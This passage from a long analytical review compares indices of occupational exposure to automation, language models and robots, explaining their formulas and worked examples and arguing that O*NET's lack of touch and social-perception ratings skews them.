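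Most occupations in the ranking are separated by very small differences in score. The average occupation scored 3.47, and half of all occupations scored between 3.40 and 3.50. Massage therapists are a clear exception at more than six standard deviations below the average, perhaps because their work consists mainly of one low-scoring activity and includes few others that could raise their average. A change of a tenth of a point could move an occupation in the middle of the ranking past hundreds of others.

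The top of the ranking fits Brynjolfsson's explanation less well. Concierges had the highest score, 3.90, and morticians, undertakers and funeral directors had 3.89. Both occupations deal with the public, and funeral directors spend much of their time with the bereaved. Brynjolfsson told MIT Sloan that services based on machine learning could mostly replace concierges and were already doing so. He seems to have meant supplying information, such as where to eat, rather than reading a guest's mood. Five years earlier, Frey and Osborne had labelled concierges by hand as a job that machines could not take over.

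The two studies also score plasterers very differently. Frey and Osborne give them a 0.84 probability of automation, while Brynjolfsson and his co-authors give them one of the five lowest scores for suitability for machine learning. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies asked about different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, and expected factory-made building parts to make construction work somewhat less varied. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors considered only learning software, which can't plaster a wall without a machine to apply the plaster.

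### Asking experts about one ability at a time

In the OECD paper *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, Lassébie and Quintini (2022) asked experts from different fields of AI research how far machines could replicate each of roughly 100 skills and abilities. They then used O*NET's ratings to connect the answers to occupations.

This design lets researchers count the bottlenecks in each job without asking anyone whether a machine could do the whole job. According to *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities are highly automatable, even in the occupations at highest risk. Lassébie and Quintini therefore expect the riskiest jobs to change rather than disappear. Their conclusion is much milder than Frey and Osborne's, although both studies rely on experts and on O*NET. Part of the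 difference comes from Frey and Osborne's labels, which classified each occupation as a whole as either automatable or not.

Several high-level cognitive skills were found to have become automatable by 2022. Highly skilled occupations still scored as safer because they also need abilities that machines lack.

A survey of abilities has a weakness for manual work, because an expert who judges finger dexterity in general has to imagine some object. The answer could differ greatly between a machine that places identical components and one that threads a tube into a vein. The OECD's researchers also depend on O*NET for information about which jobs need which ability, so no expert's view about touch could affect an occupation's score.

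Asking experts about tasks restores some of the context. Kalamova, writing for the OECD, describes exploratory studies in which experts rated how AI would perform on occupational tasks. The experts saw difficulties in intricate manual work and in handling parts of the human body, and thought AI did better in controlled settings than in unpredictable ones. They also complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous. For instance, O*NET's "draw blood from veins" covers both a calm adult and a frightened child.

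### What experts add, and how their answers age

Experts can supply knowledge that written descriptions of jobs lack. O*NET does not include, for example, the fact that a warehouse robot can find its way by barcode stickers on the floor. Frey and Osborne cite this method, used by the robot maker Kiva Systems, as a way around the problem of perception. Autor and colleagues had made the same point ten years earlier, citing the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. An engineer can judge whether a workplace can be controlled in this way. In a hospital, for instance, patients' arms would still vary even if the needles and chairs were standardized.

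Expert judgements of this kind depend on when they were made, which the resulting scores don't show. Driving is the clearest case. In 2003 Autor and his co-authors used truck driving and steering through city traffic as examples of work that computers could hardly do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers, bus drivers and delivery drivers a 1, because engineers had by then put cameras, laser sensors and detailed maps into experimental cars. Over those ten years, experts' views of what a machine could see had changed far more than drivers' work had.

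Frey and Osborne based their case for a social bottleneck partly on the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chat programs had not yet passed for human. Conversational AI has since made that evidence obsolete too, though text chat tests only part of the ability to read other people. Their evidence about robots included Baxter, a $22,000 robot that picked up objects and repeated motions a worker had shown it. Experts who had seen only Baxter could reasonably answer questions about dexterity differently from experts who have seen this year's robots.

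Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the rubric would need updating to keep up with machine learning. Frey and Osborne avoided predicting how many years it would take to overcome each bottleneck. They gave only a rough estimate of perhaps a decade or two for the high-risk jobs, which Osborne presented in his slides as a prediction of "automatability by 2030".

Frey and Osborne (2017) appeared in a journal four years after the first version, so its judgements are older than its date suggests. Other researchers have nevertheless reused the old labels in new work. *Automation, skills use and training*, a later OECD study, estimated the risk for individual workers from an international survey of adult skills. It used much more detailed information about what each person does at work, but built on the 2013 expert assessment and its bottlenecks. Better data about workers can correct a poor description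 of a job, but it doesn't update the Oxford workshop's assumption about what robots can do.

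## Indices for software: linking AI to abilities and rating task descriptions

Frey and Osborne asked whether any computer-controlled equipment could do a job. Many later indices cover only software, such as programs that recognize images or write text. Researchers link this software to occupations either through O*NET's 52 abilities or by rating O*NET's task statements one at a time. Neither method has a separate category for touch, but the two treat sight, hearing and contact with other people quite differently.

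### Ten applications and 52 abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, built the AI Occupational Exposure index from ten applications of AI. They took the list from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had tracked progress in each application since 2010. Three concern images (recognizing objects in a still picture, answering questions about a picture, and generating one), two concern sound (turning speech into text and recognizing musical tracks), three concern language (reading comprehension, language modelling and translation), and two concern games. None involves a robot or contact with an object.

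Felten and his co-authors then asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, how closely each application relates to each O*NET ability. The answers gave a relatedness score *x*ᵢⱼ between 0 and 1 for application *i* and ability *j*. Adding up the ten scores gives the exposure of the ability:

*A*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ

An ability with a relatedness of 0.5 to every application would have an exposure of 5. The score of occupation *k* is a weighted average over all 52 abilities:

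AIOE*ₖ* = Σⱼ (*A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (*L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ)

*L* is O*NET's level rating and *I* is its importance rating, each divided by the maximum of its scale so that they count equally. For chief executives, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0 for them, so its weight is 0.

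Dividing by the total weight matters for people who work with their hands. Without this step, surgeons had the third-highest exposure of any occupation and physicists the fourth. Surgeons ranked so high partly because they need abilities of every kind, and each one adds to the sum. The division removes that advantage. Felten and colleagues found that AI was most closely related to cognitive abilities, so a surgeon's steady hand adds to the denominator but adds little to the numerator.

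### A worked example

This table uses two jobs and three abilities to show how the formula treats the senses. Its numbers are invented for illustration. The weights come from the importance and level ratings in brackets.

| Ability | Exposure (*A*) | Weight for a phlebotomist | Weight for a telemarketer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near vision | 4 | 0.40 (4 of 5, 3.5 of 7) | 0.30 (3 of 5, 3.5 of 7) |
| Speech recognition | 6 | 0.30 (3 of 5, 3.5 of 7) | 0.48 (4 of 5, 4.2 of 7) |
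| Finger dexterity | 1 | 0.30 (3 of 5, 3.5 of 7) | 0.10 (2 of 5, 1.75 of 7) |

Phlebotomist: (4 × 0.40 + 6 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.30) / 1.00 = 3.70

Telemarketer: (4 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.10) / 0.88 = 4.75

Finger dexterity lowers the phlebotomist's score, which would be 4.86 without that row. Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations required slightly more dexterity than their low-risk ones, but here dexterity lowers exposure because software cannot handle objects.

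The more strongly the online raters linked near vision to the image applications, the more it counts towards exposure. But phlebotomists use near vision for more than recognizing objects in a still picture, such as following the needle as it moves. Speech recognition has a similar problem. The O*NET ability means understanding what another person says, whereas the AI application turns speech into text, which leaves out cues such as a shaky voice.

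The table has no row for touch. Suppose O*NET did rate it, with a weight of 0.30 for the phlebotomist, none for the telemarketer, and no relation to any of the ten applications. The phlebotomist's score would fall to 3.70 / 1.30, or 2.85, and the telemarketer's would stay the same. The table also has no row for social perceptiveness, because O*NET classes it as a skill rather than an ability.

The example exaggerates how much one missing ability changes the real index. Adding an ability with average weight and no relation to AI to the existing 52 would lower an occupation's score by about 2 percent, and adding one with twice the average weight would lower it by about 4 percent. A touch rating in O*NET would therefore correct the description of a phlebotomist's work without changing the index much. Averaging abilities is a larger problem because it hides a bottleneck, just as averaging tasks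 does.

### High scores for work with people

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) adapted the formula to language models by giving each application a weight and setting every weight except the one for language modelling to zero. The new scores correlated at 0.979 with the old ones. Removing all the image and sound applications thus hardly changed how occupations compared with one another, which suggests that sight and hearing had contributed little to the differences between them in the original index.

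The top of the ranking changed from genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries in 2021 to telemarketers and university teachers of English and foreign languages in the new list. Clinical, counselling and school psychologists, arbitrators and mediators all have to observe people closely, and they were in the top 20 both times.

Averages for broad job families show the same pattern. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) standardizes the language-modelling scores across 682 occupations, so that 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Education and library occupations average +1.02, and community and social service occupations, which include counsellors and social workers, average +0.89. Personal care averages −0.34, healthcare support −0.36 and construction −1.33.

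Counsellors and home care aides both have to notice when someone is upset, so that requirement can't explain why their job families' scores are so far apart. The difference probably comes from the rest of their work. Counsellors mostly listen, talk and write, and O*NET describes these tasks through oral and written abilities. Those are close to what a language model does, unlike the physical abilities an aide uses to lift, wash and dress people.

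The +0.89 is therefore not evidence that software can judge a client's state of mind, since it could equally reflect help with case notes and letters.

### A list of abilities that includes social understanding

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) replaces O*NET's abilities with 14 broader ones, drawn from psychology, research on animal minds and AI. These include visual processing, auditory processing, emotion and self-control, and understanding other people's beliefs and intentions. The index of Felten and colleagues has no equivalent category for reading other people. Touch falls under sensorimotor interaction, which covers both perceiving objects, by any sense, and handling them. According to the definition, blind people can do this well.

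Tolan and her co-authors, most of them at the European Commission's research centre, linked these abilities to 59 tasks from two worker surveys and O*NET. Six researchers marked an ability for a task only if every instance of the task required it. An ability counted if at least two of them marked it. For "carrying or moving heavy loads", all six marked sensorimotor interaction and none marked visual processing. Tolan and her co-authors acknowledge that the annotators often chose sensorimotor interaction instead of seeing or hearing.

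Under the strict rule, annotators can easily leave out a sense that workers use nearly every time. A nurse may find one vein by sight and another by touch, so neither sense is absolutely necessary for every blood draw. An annotator could reasonably mark neither, even while agreeing that every nurse needs both to do the job.

Tolan and colleagues linked the 14 abilities to 328 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. They measured how often news stories, papers and other documents mentioned each benchmark, not how well machines scored on it. To get an ability's contribution to an occupation's exposure, they multiplied the job's need for the ability by the research activity around it. Visual processing was one of the busiest research areas in 2018, but it had little weight in the annotations for most jobs, so its contribution was close to zero. Many jobs needed social understanding,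 but hardly any benchmarks tested it, so it also contributed little. Almost all the exposure came through abilities for handling ideas, such as comprehension, attention and abstraction.

Doctors ranked at the 71st percentile of 119 occupations and nurses at the 24th. Tolan and colleagues tested these results by shifting the annotators' counts up and down by one standard deviation. Nurses then ranged from the 18th to the 45th percentile, and assemblers from the 4th to the 48th. The scores of assemblers, and of some occupations that involve little handwork, such as hotel managers, evidently depend a great deal on how strictly six researchers applied the rule.

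### Rating tasks from E0 to E3

*GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock (released in 2023, published in *Science* in 2024), rates O*NET task statements rather than abilities. Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judged whether access to a language model would at least halve the time each task takes, with no loss of quality. They gave each task one of four labels, each with a score called beta.

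| Label | What would halve the time | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing in the rubric | 0 |
| E1 | A language model on its own | 1 |
| E2 | A language model with additional software built on it | 0.5 |
| E3 | A language model that can also process images | 0.5 |

An occupation's score is the average beta of its tasks, with core tasks counting for more than supplementary ones. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through trial and feedback. It found a correlation of 0.9995 between averages weighted by importance and simple averages. If the same holds for beta, the choice of weights matters little, and an occupation's score depends almost entirely on how its tasks are labeled.

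The half credit for E2 and E3 matters much more. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight, of which two are E1, four are E2 or E3, and four are E0. Its score is 0.2 + 0.4δ, where δ is the credit for the middle group. The score is 0.4 at the usual δ of 0.5, 0.2 if only direct exposure counts, and 0.6 if potential exposure counts in full. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) point out in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that no data can settle which value is right. Every task that depends on image processing is in this middle group, so how much a job's visual work adds to its score depends on a convention.

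*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), by the same MIT team, rewords the rubric for current AI systems. Its version of E0 covers tasks where "more than half of the work is inherently physical", and tasks that depend on personal contact that text or actions on a computer can't replace. It also covers live situations such as giving a speech or instructing someone, unless drafting and planning would save enough time. Handwork and face-to-face work therefore mostly score 0, and work that depends on interpreting images scores 0.5.

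### What a task statement leaves unsaid

A rater would almost certainly label O*NET's statement about drawing blood E0, because someone has to put a needle into an arm. That label is right for a chatbot, but the rater can choose it without knowing that phlebotomists feel for veins, sense the needle's resistance and watch the patient's face. The label would be the same if every phlebotomist used a vein scanner, so it doesn't measure how hard it would be to replace a sense of touch.

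When a task statement leaves out whether the work requires handling something, the score depends on what the rater imagines. Suppose a statement read "Inspect metal castings for defects". An inspector might look at the surface, run a thumb along an edge to find a burr, or tap the metal and listen for a crack. A rater who imagines only the looking would choose E3, for a score of 0.5, while one who also imagines the touching and tapping would choose E0. The statement would apply equally well to an inspector who checks photographs on a screen.

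Work with people can produce an even wider range of scores. As an example, Mouchel and colleagues reprint an O*NET statement for university psychology teachers, some of whom also treat patients. It includes "assessing psychological problems and conducting psychotherapy" but not what the therapist notices while doing so. A rater who thinks of therapy as an exchange of words might choose E1, and one who thinks the therapist has to be in the room would choose E0, so the same statement could score 1 or 0.

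Software can meet the test of halving the time a task takes without doing the hard part. Suppose a ten-minute blood test appointment consists of six minutes of identity checks, forms and labels and four minutes of work on the patient's arm. Software that cut the paperwork to one minute would halve the appointment but leave the work on the arm unchanged. O*NET lists some of the paperwork as separate tasks, so the result depends on where the rater thinks one task ends and the next begins.

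### After models gained sight, speech and computer use

Under the original rubric, image processing counted as an addition to a language model, and many uses of office software counted as needing extra programming. By 2026, chatbots could interpret images, browse the web and operate ordinary office programs, so the MIT team's rewording counts browser and office work as E1. Far fewer tasks now fall into E2 or E3 than under the 2023 labels. Some of the tasks that left those categories moved up to E1, as one would expect when the technology improves.

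The new wording still assigns E3, with a score of 0.5, to tasks in which the main obstacle is interpreting an image. Mouchel and colleagues kept this rule so that their results could be compared with the 2023 index. The rule is otherwise hard to defend, since a worker can now show a photograph to an ordinary chatbot without additional software. An inspector's visual tasks may therefore deserve full credit.

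Speech is less clear, because the new wording doesn't mention spoken conversation with the AI system. A telephone call to a customer could count as text generation, which is E1, or as a live exchange between people, which is E0. For telemarketers and call centre staff, whose work is mostly calls, this decision could determine the score.

Researchers have also tried to separate changes in the technology from changes in the rubric. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three language models score the same tasks at four stages of AI: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models and with agents that carry out work on a computer. They first split 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller steps. For each task, they then averaged three percentages:

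*E* = ⅓ [*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)]

*A* is the share of working time that AI could save, and *B* is the share of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person. *C* is the share on which people keep an advantage because that work requires physical presence, interpersonal trust, legal or institutional authority, or expert judgement that is hard to put into words.

A conversation in which AI could save 60 percent of the time and could also manage alone scores (60 + 100 + 0) / 3, or 53, if the rater thinks the client's trust in a person matters throughout. Otherwise it scores 87. Personal contact therefore lowers the score without reducing it to zero, which seems more realistic than a choice between E0 and E1. But *C* is a language model's opinion about what people prefer and need, and is not based on measurements of either.

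The average occupation's exposure rose from about 12 points out of 100 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Programmers gained 65 points over the whole period, housekeepers 11 and dishwashers 9. Splitting tasks into steps could in principle bring in sensing that O*NET omits, because the language model that wrote the steps could have drawn on other descriptions of the work. For example, it might have listed feeling for a vein as a step in a phlebotomist's work. The models that rated the steps could rate only those it listed.

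In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to build an index that doesn't depend on current technology. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with much of what people find easy. One of its four criteria is how much people differ in performing a task. Nearly everyone can sense objects through the body about equally well, perhaps because evolution had a very long time to perfect the ability, so Schaal expects such tasks to be hard for AI and expects mathematics and coding, at which people differ widely, to be easier.

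This gives bodily sensing a place in the theory, so construction, maintenance and agriculture have the lowest scores. But Schaal's criteria would give those jobs low scores no matter how good machines became at handling objects, so a change in the scores could never show that the theory had stopped working. The scores also come from O*NET task statements, and they correlate at 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

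### Searching for evidence before rating

All these ratings rely on what the raters, or the language models, already believe about AI. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel and colleagues argue that raters should consult evidence before rating a task. For each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs, their program searched about 35,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for relevant passages. A language model then received up to six of these passages, along with O*NET data on the occupation's working conditions, and chose a label from E0 to E3.

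The labels were much more stable with evidence. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed more than 20 percent of the labels without evidence and fewer than 1.6 percent with evidence. The evidence also increased the share of tasks labeled E0.

Mouchel and colleagues then took 200 cases in which the two methods disagreed and had five people choose between the labels. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70 percent of cases. All five belonged to the research group, though the labels appeared in random order without explanations. Their agreement with one another was only moderate, so the test gives only modest support to the new labels.

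The method helps least with manual work. The search found a relevant passage for at least one task in about 60 percent of occupations, and coverage was lowest in fields such as production and construction, which AI news seldom mentions. When the search found nothing, the model had to reason from the task statement and six O*NET items alone: face-to-face discussion, responsibility for other people's safety, how automated the job already is, accuracy, repetition, and writing letters and memos. The item on face-to-face discussion gives some indication of contact with people, but the six did not include O*NET's question about handling, controlling or feeling objects.

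The team's later paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested the approach more thoroughly with seven language models. Mouchel and colleagues found that adding context mainly raised or lowered scores overall and did little to improve the ranking of tasks. This weakens the case from their earlier paper, where the evidence had brought scores somewhat closer to records of how people use AI. The largest difference from the 2023 index came from the half credit for exposure that depends on further software. After adjustment to match AI use, their index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index with that credit included, but more when only direct exposure counted.

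In the later version, each model must also split a task into two to five parts and base the label on the part that takes most of the time. This stops a minor step that AI can speed up from deciding the label. But it also stops a short step from deciding it when the whole task depends on that step, such as finding a vein, which may take only a few seconds.

The models assess a hypothetical system that has no physical sensors and cannot move objects. Even if the search turned up an article about a robot that could find veins by touch, the label for drawing blood should not change, because the rubric excludes robots.

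## Indices built for robots

Indices for software score most handwork near zero because chatbots can't do it, so they can't show which manual jobs robots might take over. Two studies from autumn 2026 score occupations for robots instead. Sartor and colleagues, at MIT and New York University, rated how closely human abilities relate to the capabilities engineers want robots to have. Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, at the AI company Anthropic, asked which tasks robots can already do. Work that needs precise hands can score high on the MIT index and near zero on Anthropic's, because only the MIT team assumed that robots would have the necessary capabilities.

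### Robots in patents

Earlier researchers mostly measured robots through patents or counts of installed machines. Michael Webb built the best-known patent score in 2019. As Sartor and colleagues describe it, Webb measured how far the text of robot patents overlaps with O*NET's task statements and combined the results into one score per occupation. Patents describe machines already invented, so the score reflects the robots of past decades, most of which were factory machines programmed to repeat the same movements.

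Webb's method compares the text of patents with task statements, so anything the statements leave out, such as the search for a vein, is also missing from the comparison. A patent for an artificial fingertip that could feel a vein might share few words with O*NET's statement about drawing blood, while a patent for a machine that fills syringes could share several. The method could then count the syringe machine, which is the easier invention, and miss the fingertip, which solves the hardest part of the task.

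### Sixteen robot capabilities

Sartor and colleagues kept the method that Felten and his co-authors had used for software, including the weighting by O*NET's importance and level ratings, but replaced the list of AI applications with a list of robot capabilities. They had Google's language model Gemini extract categories from 78 academic, industry and standards documents, then merge them into 16 capabilities in eight domains.

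Manipulation covers four capabilities: grasping, turning objects within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. Perception covers two, vision and "tactile and force sensing", which means interpreting contact, material properties and forces. The other ten include travelling over ground, planning routes, physically assisting people and communicating with them. The list of robot capabilities includes touch, but O*NET's list of what workers need still doesn't.

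A small open language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It rated each pair five times in each of four roles: robotics engineer, occupational therapist, industrial engineer and safety inspector. The link for each pair is the average of its 20 ratings divided by four, which gives a value between 0 and 1. Each ability's total is the sum of its links to the 16 capabilities. Spatial orientation has the highest total, 11.75 out of a possible 16. Manual dexterity has 7.00, finger dexterity 4.51, near vision 4.14 and written comprehension 1.06.

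The model was prompted to assume that the robot already had the capability and to ignore cost, reliability and what current robots can do. A need for skilled hands therefore tends to raise an occupation's score, whereas Frey and Osborne described it as an obstacle to automation.

Across 774 occupations, pile-driver operators have the highest exposure, followed by sewing machine operators and hand sewers. University teachers and telemarketers have the lowest. Construction averages 1.12 standard deviations above the mean occupation, production work averages 0.98 above, and education and library work averages 1.45 below.

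Hand sewers rank so high partly because the job requires little besides physical abilities. In an example with invented weights, a sewer and a nurse both need manual dexterity (0.4) and near vision (0.3), but the sewer needs little oral comprehension (0.1) and the nurse needs a lot (0.5). The totals for the abilities are real, and oral comprehension's total in the study is 2.07.

Sewer: (7.00 × 0.4 + 4.14 × 0.3 + 2.07 × 0.1) / 0.8 = 5.31

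Nurse: (7.00 × 0.4 + 4.14 × 0.3 + 2.07 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 4.23

The nurse's hands are as skilled as the sewer's, but listening to patients brings down the average.

Sartor and colleagues checked how much their list of robot capabilities contributes to the ranking. They built a crude version of the index that gives a 1 to each of O*NET's 19 physical and psychomotor abilities and a 0 to the other 33. Its ranking correlates at 0.93 with the full index. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how physical O*NET rates each job, and the 78 robotics documents change it only slightly. Airline pilots, for example, rise to 14th place in the full index because their work needs spatial orientation, which the crude version ignores.

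The study's checks on its ratings are less reassuring than they look, because a ranking that depends mainly on O*NET's ratings can stay almost the same despite many mistakes about robots. A second language model, Qwen3-14B, agreed only moderately with the first about individual links (a correlation of 0.81) but produced almost the same ranking of occupations (0.98). Seven people rated 50 of the links and considered 82 percent of them closer than the first model had.

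### Why touch barely moves the ranking

Sartor and colleagues tested how much each of the index's 16 capabilities affects the ranking of occupations by removing them one at a time and recalculating the index. Removing physical collaboration and assistance moved the average occupation by 2.5 percentile points, the most of any capability. Removing tactile and force sensing moved it the least, by 0.4 points, or about three places among 774 occupations.

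A capability can affect the ranking only through its links to the 52 O*NET abilities. Robot vision can link to seven visual abilities, but O*NET has no ability for touch, so robot touch can count only through abilities whose definitions don't mention it. This explanation, which the study does not propose, fits the published numbers better than the conclusion that touch matters little for automating human work.

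Manual dexterity provides a partial test, because Sartor and colleagues publish all 16 of its links to capabilities. The four manipulation capabilities each have a link of 1.00, and the two perception capabilities have links of 0.38 and 0.17. If the paper keeps to its usual order, the 0.17 is for touch. The average of all 832 links is about 0.26, so the language model apparently rated touch as less relevant to manual dexterity than capabilities are to abilities on average.

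A weak link between touch and manual dexterity would be an odd view of how hands work, but it's a fair reading of O*NET's definition, which covers only movement. The prompt asked whether a capability would "directly" engage the requirement, so a model that takes the words literally will connect grasping to manual dexterity and link touch to it only weakly.

Another possible explanation is that related capabilities may raise the scores of the same occupations. If robot touch and robot grasping did so, removing touch alone would change little even if its links were strong. Sartor and colleagues investigated this by removing whole domains of capabilities. The table compares the effect of removing a domain with the sum of the effects of removing its capabilities separately, in percentile points.

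| Domain | Separate effects, added up | Effect of removing the whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation (four capabilities) | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Locomotion and mobility (two) | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Human–robot interaction (two) | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Perception and sensing (two) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The four manipulation capabilities clearly substitute for one another, since removing them together has 2.5 times the effect of removing them separately. Vision and touch do not, because removing both has slightly less effect than the separate removals would suggest. So overlap with robot vision doesn't lower the measured importance of robot touch.

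Grasping might still be masking the effect of touch. The study puts the two in different domains, so no published test removes them together. The figures for manual dexterity count against this explanation, because touch added only about 0.17 to a total of 7.00, which left little for grasping to mask. But manual dexterity is only one of 52 abilities, and touch may be more strongly linked to others, such as arm-hand steadiness. The missing ability is probably a larger cause than grasping, but the published numbers can't rule grasping out.

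Two calculations could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could remove touch together with the four manipulation capabilities and see whether the average occupation moves by much more than 11.6 points. They could also add "feeling" as a 53rd ability, using the 1991 Dictionary of Occupational Titles ratings for its importance in each occupation, and repeat the removal test. If removing touch then shifted the ranking about as much as removing vision does, the gap in O*NET would explain most of the present result.

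The index assumes that robots have a sense of touch. Adding touch as an ability would therefore probably increase the exposure of jobs that need more of it, and would not make nurses or hand sewers look safer.

The index has a similar problem with reading other people. The robot list has an entry for social, verbal and non-verbal communication, and removing it changes the average occupation's score by 0.7 points. The entry's link to oral expression has the maximum value, 1.00, but social perceptiveness isn't among the 52 abilities. A robot that could tell when a patient was frightened would therefore affect the index only to the extent that the language model linked that capability to abilities such as speaking and listening.

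### What a sum of capabilities cannot show

Sartor and colleagues concede that their index "cannot represent a task that requires several capabilities at once". It adds up the capabilities as though each could do some of the work on its own. Even with complete information about touch, the index could not show that a robot had failed because it lacked touch.

Suppose that inserting a needle takes vision, grip and touch, and that a robot meets 90 percent of the task's requirement for vision, 90 percent for grip and 10 percent for touch. The average is 63 percent, which overstates how close the robot is to drawing blood if the task fails whenever one of the three fails. In that case the robot can do no better than its weakest capability, and 10 percent is a more accurate score.

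The two measures also imply different investment priorities. Raising touch from 10 to 50 percent raises the average by 13 points. It raises the weakest-capability measure by 40 points, while improving the robot's vision wouldn't change that measure. The removal test is meant partly to find the capabilities where a technical advance would allow the most new automation, and a sum does this badly when tasks have bottlenecks. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows how much work each capability reaches, not how close engineers are to achieving that capability.

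They describe the whole index as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. This fits the assumption that robots will gain every capability on the list, but the index is a relative score, so it doesn't measure the share of any job that robots could do. Hand sewers rank third, which means only that the job's abilities are closer to the list than those of 771 other occupations.

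### Rating tasks by what robots can do now

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) provides the missing shares by rating tasks. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. The definition includes automatic car washes and warehouse arms but excludes surgical systems that a doctor steers throughout, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study.

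Anthropic's language model Claude rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from some 900 occupations on whether an already demonstrated robot could do them and, if so, in what setting. The Korean news report *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) gives an example of each setting.

| Level | Where a present-day robot can do the task | Example of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nowhere | None |
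| E1 | Only in a place designed for the robot | Factory assembly line |
| E2 | In a reasonably orderly workplace | Warehouse |
| E3 | In unpredictable surroundings | Public road |

These labels look like those of Eloundou and colleagues but mean different things. On their scale, E1 gets full credit and E3 gets half, while on the robot scale E1 is the lowest level above zero and E3 is the highest. The scales are easy to confuse because Anthropic also uses the scores from Eloundou and colleagues in its own measure of exposure to language models.

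An occupation's score is the average level of its tasks, from 0 to 3, weighted by the time each takes. Occupations with the same score can therefore differ in how much of the work robots could do. A job that is half E3 tasks and half E0 tasks by time scores 1.5, and the employer still needs a person for half the day. A job split evenly between E1 and E2 tasks also scores 1.5, but robots could do all of it if the employer rebuilt the workplace around them.

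Physical tasks take up 46 percent of working time in the United States. 최 reports that robots can do 74 percent of that physical work under some conditions, or 34 percent of all working hours (0.46 × 0.74). They can do most of it only in limited settings. Anthropic also found that workers exposed to robots are more likely to be men, to have less education and to earn less.

Robots and language models together could affect tasks that take about 80 percent of working time. Anthropic describes the remaining 20 percent as highly interpersonal work or work that needs physical skills robots lack. Its other figures suggest that physical work robots can't do takes roughly 12 percent of working time (46 minus 34). If language models can't help with that work either, the other 8 percent is interpersonal work such as counselling or live negotiation.

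The method partly avoids the problem of O*NET's omission of touch. A rater can judge whether any robot has drawn blood without knowing that phlebotomists feel for veins. If a robot succeeded, the score would rise whether it found the vein by touch, by ultrasound or in some other way. The same success would not change the index built from abilities unless somebody revised the list of capabilities or the links.

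One weakness of the method is that a demonstration shows only that a machine has done a task, not that it can do it every day for any patient. The levels partly account for this, since a robot that could draw blood only from calm adults in a specially equipped room would earn E1, but they don't account for how often a robot fails within a setting. The ratings also depend on what Claude knows about robots, which may be little for many tasks because news about robots concentrates on warehouses, cars and humanoid prototypes.

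### What robots cost

According to Anthropic, robots can do the work in about a third of the country's working hours but are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If both figures describe working time, robots are cheaper for about 1 percent of the work they can technically do.

최's report uses welding as an example. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the quality of the work. Automating all of this would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots already compete on price. They can do 97 percent of the work, so employers don't have to buy several kinds of machine to cover side tasks.

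The cost comparison therefore includes a bottleneck that the exposure score leaves out. The employer has to keep employing the welder until machines can also climb the ladder and move the heavy parts at a reasonable price.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff project that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices continue to fall by about 3 percent a year. Prices would then be about 30 percent of today's level (0.97 to the power of 40). 최 reports from the same study that a 20 percent fall in prices would make robots cost-competitive for physical tasks that take 0.8 percent of working time. At 3 percent a year, that fall would take a little over seven years.

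The same arithmetic applies to the welder. If the robots cost five times as much as the person, and wages stay where they are, the number of years *t* until the costs match is

0.97^*t* = 1/5, so *t* = ln 5 / −ln 0.97 ≈ 53

If wages rose by 1 percent a year, the wait would shorten to about 40 years. A small change in the assumptions therefore moves the date by more than a decade, and none of these dates should count as a forecast for a particular job.

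The weakest assumption is that prices will keep falling at their past rate. Sartor and colleagues point out that installing and programming a robot is a major cost compared with the machine itself. They argue that robots that can switch between tasks and objects would need less of that work. If they're right, the cost of a working robot could fall much faster than the price of its parts has. Past prices come mostly from machines that needed separate setup for each job.

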